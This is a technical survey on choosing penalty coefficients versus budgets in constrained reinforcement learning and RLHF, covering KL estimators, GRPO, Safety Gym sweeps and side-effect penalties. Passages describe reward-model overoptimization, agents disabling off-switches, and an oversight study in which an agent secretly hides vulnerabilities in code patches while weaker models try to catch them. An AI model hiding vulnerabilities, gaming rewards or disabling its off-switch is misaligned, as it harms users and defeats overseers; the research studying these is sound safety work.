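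For K1 in the loss, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues used this version in the runs that collapsed. For K3 in the loss, the remaining gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), with the two policies swapped. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself. K1 in the reward also gives the correct gradient.

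Swapping the policies changes which policy is best. With K3 in the loss, the best policy is

π(y) = β·π₀(y)/(μ − r(y))

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent that starts with a 10% success rate shows the size of the difference:

| β | Correct KL penalty | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.233 | 20% success, 0.04 nats | 25% success, 0.10 nats |
| 0.455 | 50% success, 0.51 nats | 62% success, 0.80 nats |
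| 0.228 | 90% success, 1.76 nats | 80% success, 1.37 nats |

A designer who calculates β = 0.455 for a budget of 0.51 nats would exceed the budget by more than 50%. Multiplying β by a constant wouldn't fix this, because with K3 the policy drifts too far at high β and too little at low β.

With only two reward levels, every policy in the table is still the best one for its KL, so only the step from coefficient to cost fails. With three or more levels, the K3 formula generally gives a different policy from the exponential tilt, and no β produces the best policy for the budget, so both steps fail.

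### How much does the wrong KL gradient matter?

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that K3 in the loss and the correct penalty gave similar rewards at the same KL. They attribute this to the two orders of KL being nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference. But getting similar rewards at the same KL doesn't show that a given β leads to the same KL under both penalties. In the table, both penalties follow the same curve of reward against KL but stop at different points on it.

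In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model started far from a 70-billion-parameter reference and was trained to imitate it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while training with K3 in the loss made little progress.

That experiment also exposed a problem with penalizing each token separately. An early token affects what the model writes next, and so how far it drifts later, but a separate loss for each token ignores this effect. Accounting for the effect reduced the KL faster.

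At a fixed coefficient, K3 in the loss can restrain a model less than intended. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.5. K3 in the loss left a larger gap between the model's probabilities and the reference model's than K2 did. K1 in the loss gave almost the same training curves as no penalty.

They attribute this to the pull that K3 exerts on each sampled answer. If the model gives an answer 100 times as often as the reference does, the correct pull back towards the reference is ln 100, or 4.6, but K3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the model gives the answer a hundredth as often, the correct pull is again 4.6 in size, but K3's is 99. These large pulls make training noisy because they come from answers that the model rarely gives, and a small sample may miss them.

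Shah and colleagues found that the correct version, K1 in the reward, also produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.0% on a mathematics test with K1 in the reward and 61.3% with K3 in the loss. On college physics questions, the scores were 50.8% and 42.9%. They matched the models on β, not on KL. Lowering β also raised accuracy, so part of the difference may come from how tightly each penalty constrained the model.

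Some developers have fixed the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that produced the answer. This ratio is 1 right after sampling, so the estimate doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio supplies the missing part of each token's gradient. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the training library verl offers a version that reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. According to the paper, K2's gradient is also biased when the answers come from an older policy.

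As of late 2026, nearly every implementation of GRPO still got the gradient wrong, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons. GRPO is a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. The collection recommends putting the KL in the reward and recording which estimate a run used and where. It also warns that the same recipe gives different results in different libraries because they average the loss differently by default.

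### Other mismatches between penalty and budget

Rescaling rewards can change how strongly β penalizes KL relative to reward, even when the KL gradient is correct. As Liu and colleagues describe, GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group but doesn't rescale the KL penalty. When an agent succeeds half the time, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a success counts about double. At a 99% success rate, it is about 0.1 in a large group, so a success counts about ten times as much as it would without rescaling. A fixed β therefore penalizes KL less and less, relative to reward, as the success rate rises from 50% to 99%.

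For the agent that starts at a 10% success rate, β = 0.455 should lead to a 50% success rate and a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. With groups of eight answers and GRPO's rescaling, the reward and the penalty balance only at a success rate of about 95%, where the KL divergence is about 2 nats.

Discounting can cause a similar mismatch for ordinary costs. Safety Gym limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, while most learning algorithms maximize discounted totals. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 on each of the first 25 steps has a discounted cost of about 22. A second robot that incurs the same cost on each of the last 25 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.001. Both have an undiscounted cost of 25, but at λ = 1 the penalty hardly affects the second robot.

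If costs were spread evenly over the episode, the designer could convert the budget of 25 into a discounted budget of about 2.5. But the penalty encourages the agent to postpone costs, so the conversion may stop working once training starts. Both steps can fail because the coefficient controls the discounted cost, and the best policy for a discounted budget may not be the best for an undiscounted one. Paternain and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the budget as a limit on discounted cost.

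### What approximate training still guarantees

Everett's theorem assumes that training finds the exact maximum, but a weaker version holds without that assumption. Let π̂ be a trained policy whose penalized score is within δ of the highest possible score:

J(π̂) − λ·C(π̂) ≥ J(π) − λ·C(π) − δ for every policy π

Rearranging gives

J(π) ≤ J(π̂) + δ + λ·[C(π) − C(π̂)]

If π costs no more than π̂, the last term is zero or negative, so J(π) is at most J(π̂) + δ. The trained policy's return is therefore within δ of the best return among policies that cost no more than it does. Like the original theorem, this result does not require convexity. It also holds for a limited network if "every policy" means every policy that the network can represent.

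The result doesn't determine what that cost will be. With β = 0.455, the agent that starts at a 10% success rate gets its highest penalized score at 50%, where its KL is 0.51 nats. At 40% or 60%, its penalized score can be only 0.009 lower, but its KL is 0.31 or 0.75 nats. A difference in score that small is easy to miss in a noisy training curve.

The cost can be further off where the frontier bends less. If the frontier's slope falls by at least a for each extra unit of budget, a policy within δ of the maximum has a cost within √(2δ/a) of the right one. With a = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the cost can be off by up to 1 unit. Where the frontier is straight, a is zero and the formula gives no limit.

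Designers usually don't know δ, because they don't know the highest possible score. A KL penalty is an exception, since that score is β·ln Z(β) for a single prompt and anyone with enough scored samples from the reference can estimate it. For other costs, comparing two runs can at least show that δ is large. Suppose the runs use coefficients λ₁ < λ₂, have costs C₁ and C₂, and fall short of their best scores by δ₁ and δ₂. Adding their two inequalities gives

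δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ (λ₂ − λ₁)·(C₂ − C₁)

Suppose an agent trained with λ = 1 has a cost of 20 and one trained with λ = 2 has a cost of 25. Then the amounts by which the two agents fall short of their best possible penalized scores add up to at least 5 units of return.

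## What happens to cost and divergence when the coefficient is varied in practice?

For exact maximizers, a higher coefficient never leads to a higher cost. Real training stops short of the maximum, so this may not hold in a *sweep*, which trains agents at several fixed coefficients and compares them. Researchers have run sweeps with simulated robots, language models and agents in gridworlds (toy worlds made of squares). As the coefficient rises, cost may fall gradually, fall in jumps or not fall at all, and a second run may give a different result.

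### Eight robot tasks

Spoor and colleagues trained robots with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% higher than the last. In four of the eight tasks, a robot on a flat plane circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant runs as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. Each setting had ten random seeds and 35 million training steps, and the cost is the average over the last 5% of training. The study took 2,480 runs, including those that adjusted λ automatically.

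Averaged over seeds, cost fell as λ rose in all eight tasks. Return also fell, except over short ranges of λ in the box-pushing and hopper tasks, where it rose slightly. Exact maximizers of the penalized objective can't produce such a rise. Spoor and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from smoothing very noisy results.

Plotting return against cost gives an estimate of each task's frontier, and the shapes differ a lot. In the circling task, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then barely rises. In the button task, it climbs at a nearly constant rate. The hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. This curve can't be the true frontier, because randomizing between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one would give a higher return than the policies near 300 at the same average cost. Either training failed to find better policies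 there or the network couldn't represent them.

The average curves don't show how widely individual runs vary. Spoor and colleagues found the λ at which each curve crosses a given cost limit, then trained ten new agents with that λ. For the half-cheetah with a limit of 400, the mean cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. Costs can't be negative, so some runs must have far exceeded the limit. Seven runs near zero and three near 950 would give about the same figures. If individual runs do split this way, the average cost can fall smoothly as λ rises even though each agent jumps from one behaviour to another, as the factory did.

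### What λ means in these runs

The training code rescales the cost gradient, as Stooke and colleagues did, so that it has the same length as the reward gradient at λ = 1 in every task. The actual penalty per unit of cost is therefore λ times the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the original cost gradient's length, and this ratio changes during training.

The rescaling also changes which λ matches a limit. At the best policy for a limit that restricts the agent, the reward and cost gradients point the same way, and the ratio of their lengths is the shadow price. Rescaling makes the effective penalty coefficient λ times the shadow price, so the two are equal only if λ = 1. With exact gradients, λ = 1 would therefore match every such limit, while a lower value would keep pushing the cost up and a higher one would keep pushing it down.

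Noise in the measured gradients changes their lengths and makes the response to λ more gradual. Still, the estimated λ for a limit of 25 was between 0.73 and 1.70 in six of the eight tasks. The curves of cost against λ therefore depend partly on gradient noise and may look different in code that doesn't rescale.

### Aiming for a limit

Each task had two limits, which makes 16 cases. In each, Spoor and colleagues compared the fixed λ with dual ascent and with a PID controller. These are the costs for the four running tasks at a limit of 400, with standard deviations:

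| Task | Fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
| Half-cheetah | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
| Ant | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

In all four tasks, the cost varied less when the controller adjusted λ. The mean cost came within 25% of the limit in 7 of the 16 cases with a fixed λ, 11 with PID and all 16 with dual ascent.

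The fixed λ produced costs both above and below the limit. On the circling task, the value chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.75. The PID agents had a cost of 23.4, almost five times as high, but only 2% more return. When large changes in cost hardly affect the return, little in training drives the cost toward a particular value.

If we count only methods whose mean cost met the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in seven cases, PID in six and the fixed λ in two. In the goal-reaching task with a limit of 25, all three methods had a mean cost above the limit.

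The PID controller had only one setting, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001, which may have changed λ too slowly for some tasks. For the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, the estimated λ was 4.67. Starting from λ = 1 and updating every 20,000 steps, the controller would need an average violation of about 21 throughout training to reach that value. It ended with a cost of 27.5. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this setting than about PID control in general.

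The relation between λ and cost also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on the circling task, soft actor-critic's frontier had lower return than PPO's at the same cost.

### Sweeps with classifiers

Supervised learning is less noisy, so it shows the effect of the coefficient more clearly. The small classifier from the previous section had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues trained it with a penalty coefficient of zero and with 19 others from 0.0001 to 100.

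None of the 20 coefficients brought the average probability within a percentage point of the target. The average stayed at about 50% for coefficients up to 0.1, then rose to 54% at 1, 75% at 2.15 and 89% at 4.6. Fifteen of the same 20 numbers had worked as step sizes for dual ascent. Those 15 runs classified 84% of the training examples correctly, compared with 74% for the run with a coefficient of 2.15.

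Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer sweep may well find a suitable coefficient. The probability rose steadily with the coefficient and passed 70% somewhere between 1 and 2.15, and dual ascent settled between those values, at 1.83. In practice, though, the useful coefficients occupy a narrow part of the range, while the useful step sizes cover more than four orders of magnitude.

In a second test, they trained an image classifier with a penalty on the share of its weights in use, aiming for at most 50%. Coefficients of 0.001 and 1 gave shares of 84.5% and 25.3%, and they then repeatedly halved the interval between them on a logarithmic scale. The fifth halving gave 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. All seven results were in the order that theory predicts, so the search worked, but it took seven training runs.

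### KL divergence in language models

Theory predicts that the KL divergence falls smoothly as the KL penalty coefficient β rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a proxy reward model and scored them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. Whatever the value of β, the gold score followed the same curve as the policy moved away from its starting point. β affected only where on that curve a run ended, and the penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have done.

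The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was larger with a KL penalty. Since the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, the penalized policies must have had higher proxy scores at that KL. The tilting formula predicts this, because a tilted policy has the highest proxy reward for its KL. In these experiments the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score, and Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning runs.

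*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their curve as rising with the square root of KL and then declining. Writing D for the square root of KL, the formula is

gold score = D·(a − b·ln D)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1 at 1 nat, peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and is back to 0.98 at 25 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits models trained directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It predicted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

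Once quality has peaked, a larger KL budget lowers it but still raises the proxy reward, so the shadow price in proxy reward remains positive. A β that matches the budget therefore does not mean the budget is sensible.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) suggests that the curve of reward against KL is fairly repeatable. It trained models to summarize posts and hold conversations, using PPO and a new algorithm, and varied the KL coefficient so that runs ended at different divergences. The two algorithms gave very similar rewards at the same KL, with differences that looked like noise. But two algorithms can follow the same curve and still end at different points on it for the same β, as the correct KL penalty and K3 in the loss did in the earlier example.

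Other sweeps record behaviour or accuracy instead of KL. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) tried five values of β for a language-model agent that plays Crafter, a survival game, and chooses when to write itself a plan:

- **β = 0.05:** the agent planned only once, at the start of the game.
- **β from 0.1 to 0.2:** performance held up across the range, and was best at 0.1.
- **β = 0.3:** the agent stayed so close to the reference that it kept attempting invalid actions.

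A plateau with abrupt changes on both sides resembles the factory's three plans. But a KL penalty should smooth such changes, and five values are too few to tell a jump from a steep slope. Training may also have got stuck at the single early plan, even though a better policy exists for β = 0.05.

*AGPO* (2026) tried much smaller values on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly with each increase in β on all five tests:

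| Test | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

The drop is consistent with the theorem that return never rises with the coefficient, but the tilted policy can't explain its size. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, tilting with β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The best policy would then succeed practically every time at all three values of β, on any problem the reference ever solves. The differences more likely reflect training speed or noise. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts hardly changed.

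With β = 0, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, so theory doesn't determine the KL. In practice it can stay moderate. Lambert shows that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without a penalty for about a million episodes, its KL rose at first and then drifted up and down. He also cites evidence that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the original model. A low KL at the end of a run therefore doesn't prove that the penalty kept it low.

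### Two routes to the same coefficient

The previous section left open whether a coefficient's past values affect where training ends. One experiment comes close to testing this. Suppose a model trains to the best policy for β, which multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β). If this policy becomes the new reference and the model trains again with the same β, the total factor is exp(2r/β), the same as if β were halved and the original reference kept. In general, i rounds of training with the reference reset each time give the same policy as training with β/i and the original reference.

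*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in steps worked notably better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still. The paper attributes the reset's advantage to keeping the policy near the region where the reward model had proved reliable in the last round, which lowering β doesn't do. The two methods have the same best policy only if every round trains to convergence, which doesn't happen in real runs.

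The experiment changes the reference as well as the coefficient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of past coefficients. It does show that a correct formula for the best policy can fail to predict what training produces.

Developers usually choose β by hand or with a grid search, according to *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026). The paper instead derives a value by treating fine-tuning as a game against an observer who tries to detect that the model has changed. At equilibrium, the developer maximizes the usual penalized reward, with a β that depends only on the reward, the prompts and the reference policy.

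### Side-effect penalties as costs

The penalty of Turner and colleagues, called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), compares acting with doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total that the agent could still achieve on another goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose there are two other goals, worth 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a vase changes them to 6 and 6, so the penalty is (4 + 1)/15, or one third. Increases count as much as decreases, which discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so would make it better able to pursue almost any goal.

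*Relative reachability* instead penalizes the loss of options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the average drop, over all states, in how easily the agent can reach them. With two intact vases, the agent can reach four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the other vase raises the total penalty to 3/4.

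Both penalties need a baseline. It can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, or the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The theory for CMDPs covers such a penalty if the penalty assigns a fixed number to each state and action, because its expected value is then linear in the occupancy measure. AUP meets this condition once the values Qᵢ are fixed, since it compares two actions in the same state, and Qᵢ describes the best the agent could do, not what its current policy does. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline also meets it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty depends on how that world has developed, so the designer has to add that world's state to the MDP's state before the theory applies.

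In both papers' experiments, however, the agents learned their auxiliary values or reachability estimates during training. The cost of an action therefore changed over time, and the coefficient that matches a given budget could change too.

### Sweeps in gridworlds

A gridworld has finitely many states and actions, so its frontier should consist of straight segments joined at kinks, and its agents' behavior should plateau and jump as λ varies. Turner and colleagues found this pattern. In one of their worlds, taking the short route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. With a small λ, agents took that route. With a medium λ, they reached the goal and kept the crate out of the corner. With λ above 1, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeded the reward, and they never reached it.

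The lower threshold depends on the auxiliary goals, which were drawn at random for each trial. A tally over many trials can therefore change gradually with λ even if each agent switches behavior at a sharp threshold. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that the first working agent is cautious.

A value of λ that works in one world may fail in another. In one test, the agent has to leave its off-switch alone. With the basic version of AUP, which compares only the immediate effects of an action, it did so only when λ was above 1, but at that setting it would be useless in the crate world. A version that looks nine steps ahead passed all five tests with λ = 0.67.

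Krakovna and colleagues tried eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and reported results for the best one in each world. They chose it using a score that reflects the designer's true preferences, and a designer with a new task wouldn't have that score. Their results therefore show how well each penalty works with its best coefficient, but they don't show how carefully the coefficient needs to be tuned.

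Some penalties still failed, including a simple one for making the baseline state unreachable, which never kept the box out of the corner. This penalty takes its maximum value after any irreversible push, whether the box ends up in the corner or beside the path, so no coefficient can make it distinguish the two outcomes.

In another environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish away. Relative reachability and AUP both penalize the agent when the customer eats, if the starting state is the baseline. Because the two routes earn the same reward, any positive coefficient is enough to make the agent take the dish away. Agents without a penalty mostly left the dish alone.

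*SafeLife* uses larger grids in which agents create and remove patterns of living cells. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a sweep of λ in which a higher penalty almost always lowered performance and no single value was clearly the best. In worlds where new patterns appear by themselves, the penalty increased one kind of damage, because agents destroyed those patterns to bring the world closer to its initial state. This is consistent with the rule that cost never rises with the coefficient, because the rule applies to the penalized quantity, which here was the distance from the initial state.

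Results also plateaued across penalty sizes in a gridworld with an ordinary cost limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) trained agents with reward penalties of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10. The three largest all worked well, while a penalty of 0.001 had little more effect than none. The paper tested no values between 0.001 and 1, so it is unclear whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually in that range.

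### A side-effect penalty with an explicit target

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give an AUP-style penalty a target. A capable agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness U. Weaker models, the overseers, also score each action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for the action and their scores for a designated safe action. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ and then updates the coefficient:

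λ ← λ + η·(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the action caused, from 0 to 1, and α is the target for average harm. This is dual ascent during deployment, except that the penalty applies to the overseers' scores while the limit applies to harm, so λ is not the shadow price of the limit.

Adding up all the updates to the penalty coefficient λ after T actions shows that average harm exceeds the target α by exactly the total change in λ divided by ηT, where η is the step size. Once λ passes a threshold, the system always picks the safe action, which we assume causes no harm, so λ can't rise much further. If λ starts at zero, the threshold is 1 and η is 0.3, average harm over 300 actions can exceed the target by at most 1.4 percentage points. This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

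They tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, called ten times, scored the patches, and the least thorough patch served as the safe action. The last column of the table shows the calculated result of choosing randomly between the safe patch and the most thorough one while deploying as many vulnerable patches as the method did.

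| Target for vulnerable patches | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

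The controller kept the rate of harm close to the target, and higher targets produced higher rates. But the method solved only one to four more of the 300 issues than the coin toss would have. The overseers' scores added little information about which patches were safe.

Violation rates also stayed close to the targets in text-based adventure games that test ethical behaviour. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a limit. In a test on the software issues that simulated changing conditions, the chance of a secret instruction rose from 20% to 80% and then fell back. With a target of 10%, the violation rates in the three phases were 12.0%, 11.1% and 10.2%.

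Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ. In their gridworld, an agent crosses a field where animals are common in summer and rare in winter, and every step onto an occupied square counts as harm. The agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps with λ fixed at 0.2, and the adaptive version, given that rate as its target, caused harm on 22.9%. The adaptive version's harm rate had a lower standard deviation across five seeds (0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3), and its total reward was higher (70, compared with 62).

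They argue that no single λ suits both seasons. But by Everett's theorem, an agent that exactly maximized its long-run reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of harm would get at least as much reward as under any changing penalty with the same average harm. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it looked only one step ahead and was penalized for changes in auxiliary values instead of for harm. A changing λ could therefore make up for some of what it ignored.

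## Should one fix the coefficient or the budget?

In the original factory example, a charge of 1 per tonne and a limit of 4 tonnes both lead the agent to run by day. Now suppose the factory's product doubles in value, so every plan earns twice the profit:

| Plan | Emissions (cost) | New profit (return) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run by day | 4 | 10 | 6 | **2** |
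| Run round the clock | 10 | 20 | **10** | 0 |

If the charge stays at 1, the agent switches to running round the clock, and emissions rise from 4 tonnes to 10. Under a fixed limit of 4 tonnes, it keeps running by day, and the coefficients that match this limit double, from between 5/6 and 1.25 to between 5/3 and 2.5.

A fixed coefficient works better than a fixed budget when the agent starts planning over a longer period. Suppose profits return to their old level but the agent now plans two days at a time, so each plan's profit and emissions both double. At λ = 1, running by day still scores highest, with 10 − 8 = 2. But a limit of 4 tonnes now forces the factory to stay shut unless the designer doubles it. So the designer has to update a coefficient when return changes relative to cost, and a budget when it has to cover more activity.

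Holding emissions steady isn't always right either. If each tonne does 1 unit of damage, the factory should emit more once its product is worth more, because running round the clock adds 10 in profit and only 6 in damage. But if the fifth tonne kills the fish in a river, the factory should not emit more.

### The case for budgets

The best-known argument for budgets in reinforcement learning comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty coefficient will meet a safety specification. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a coefficient that produces a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe while it is learning.

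They also conjecture that limits carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This mainly supports keeping cost separate from reward, which a designer could also do with a fixed coefficient. The factory example supports the budget itself, because changing the reward there required a new coefficient but not a new limit.

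One objection is that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, so constraints only move the design problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they do rewards.

Setting a budget doesn't guarantee that the agent meets it. Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms with unconstrained PPO across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. PPO with an adaptive coefficient had 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, meaning cost above the limit, but 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new coefficient at every update, had 59% of the excess cost and 78% of the return. None of these agents used a fixed coefficient, so the results can't show whether setting a budget works better than fixing a well-chosen coefficient.

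Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because others can check and contest it, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement too, but can pass for routine tuning. For example, a team whose language model must never give unsafe answers might lower the penalty a little and gain some helpfulness. The model would then give a few unsafe answers that nobody had decided to allow.

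### Objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues largely accept one of the five objections they discuss to their position, which is that a penalty is often the better choice for a soft preference or for a rough proxy with no obvious threshold. In these cases, a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies.

Two of the objections are that fixed penalties fit into ordinary training code and that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. The reply is that Lagrangian methods keep most of the same code, and that an acceptable trade-off does not necessarily meet the requirement. In two timing tests, adapting the coefficient slowed training by 5.2% and 1.6%, which is far less computation than the seven full runs used to search for a fixed coefficient.

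Another objection to fixing the budget is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add their own hyperparameters. Proponents of constrained training reply that the penalized problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. This reply is only partly convincing, because a fixed coefficient can't oscillate, and some of the instability in the earlier experiments came from the controller that adjusts the coefficient.

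The last objection is that a model can meet the limit on its training data and still violate it in use. Ramirez and colleagues agree, but note that a penalty has the same weakness.

They recommend deciding first whether something is a preference or a requirement. Some requirements need no coefficient. If a robot's torque must stay below a maximum, for instance, the designer can build the network so that it can't output more. For large networks without such a shortcut, they suggest starting with plain dual ascent and adding damping if it oscillates.

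### Charging only for the excess

A designer can also keep the limit and charge only for going over it:

maximize J(π) − c·max(0, C(π) − d)

Optimization texts call this an *exact penalty*, because a finite coefficient c gives the exact solution of the constrained problem. The proof uses the straight line that touches the frontier at d, whose slope is a matching coefficient λ. A policy with a cost of C > d returns at most R*(d) + λ·(C − d), and its penalty is c·(C − d). When c is larger than λ, its score is below R*(d). Policies within the budget have no penalty, so the best of them scores R*(d), more than any policy over the budget.

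This charge only has to exceed the shadow price, whereas an ordinary charge has to match it. With a limit of 4 tonnes and c = 2, the factory runs by day both before and after its profits double. An ordinary charge of 2 would have shut the factory down before its profits doubled.

The one-sided charge can also produce solutions that no ordinary charge can. When the day plan earned only 3, no λ made the agent choose it. With a limit of 4 tonnes, running round the clock earns 7 more than the day plan but exceeds the limit by 6 tonnes, so any c above 7/6 makes the day plan best. No line touches the frontier from above at this budget, so c has to exceed the largest average gain in profit per tonne of excess.

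This form suits safety requirements, which, as Ray and colleagues note, tend to saturate at a threshold. Its drawback is that noise in the measured cost can switch the whole penalty on and off during training, because the penalty's gradient is c·∇C just above the limit and zero just below it. A very large c makes each jump in the gradient larger. The designer therefore still has to choose c with some care, although a wide range of values gives the right optimum.

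The excess also depends on the policy's average cost, so the designer can't subtract it from the reward at each step. A penalty on each day's excess would penalize the factory's policy of tossing a coin between 4 and 10 tonnes, even though that policy meets an average limit of 7 tonnes.

### Why a fixed KL limit can fail

The strongest theoretical result in favour of coefficients concerns the KL divergence between one update and the next. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) compares a limit on this divergence, as in TRPO, with a fixed penalty on it. Several popular algorithms had been derived with a penalty but implemented with a limit, because a limit seemed easier to tune.

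Consider a choice between two slot machines. One pays Δ more on average, but payouts are noisy. The agent plays in phases of τ plays each. After each phase, it estimates the difference in average payouts from that phase's plays alone and updates its probability of choosing the better machine. The fixed-coefficient and fixed-budget updates both have exact solutions, so imperfect training can't explain the results.

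With a fixed penalty, the update adds a constant η times the new estimate to the log-odds of choosing the better machine. A small estimate therefore has a small effect, and errors in different phases tend to cancel. With a KL limit of η, the agent moves as far as the limit allows towards whichever machine looked better, even if the estimated difference is tiny.

Duality explains the difference. For a given KL limit, the matching penalty coefficient shrinks roughly in proportion to the estimated difference in payouts. A fixed limit therefore penalizes policy changes less when the evidence for them is weak.

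If Δ is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each phase has 20 plays, the estimate has the wrong sign in at least 13% of phases. After one phase with the wrong sign, an agent that had always chosen the better machine would choose it with probability exp(−η), which is 90% for a limit of 0.1 nats and 37% for a limit of 1 nat.

These mistakes never stop, so the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the better machine, grows in proportion to the number of plays T. With σ as the noise's standard deviation and Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Lazić and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least

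(Δ/2) · Φ(−√τ·Δ/(2σ)) · (1 − exp(−η)) · (T − τ)

In the example, the agent loses at least 0.003 per play with a limit of 0.1 and at least 0.02 with a limit of 1, however long it trains. With a fixed penalty, regret over T plays grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.

Simulations with 100 phases of 20 plays gave the same result. The penalized agent settled on the better machine at every setting. The limited agent often found it sooner but kept switching away, even when Δ was twice as large.

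The evidence from neural networks is weaker. In a task where agents guessed handwritten digits, the large gain came from replacing the penalized objective with others that are easier to optimize. In three simulated control tasks, the agent trained with a limit found good policies, but in the two harder ones it learned more slowly and oscillated more near the optimum. On the easiest task it also oscillated more with a log-linear policy, though using a neural network reduced the oscillation. Lazić and colleagues showed only the best of several settings for each method, so their experiments don't test whether a limit is easier to tune.

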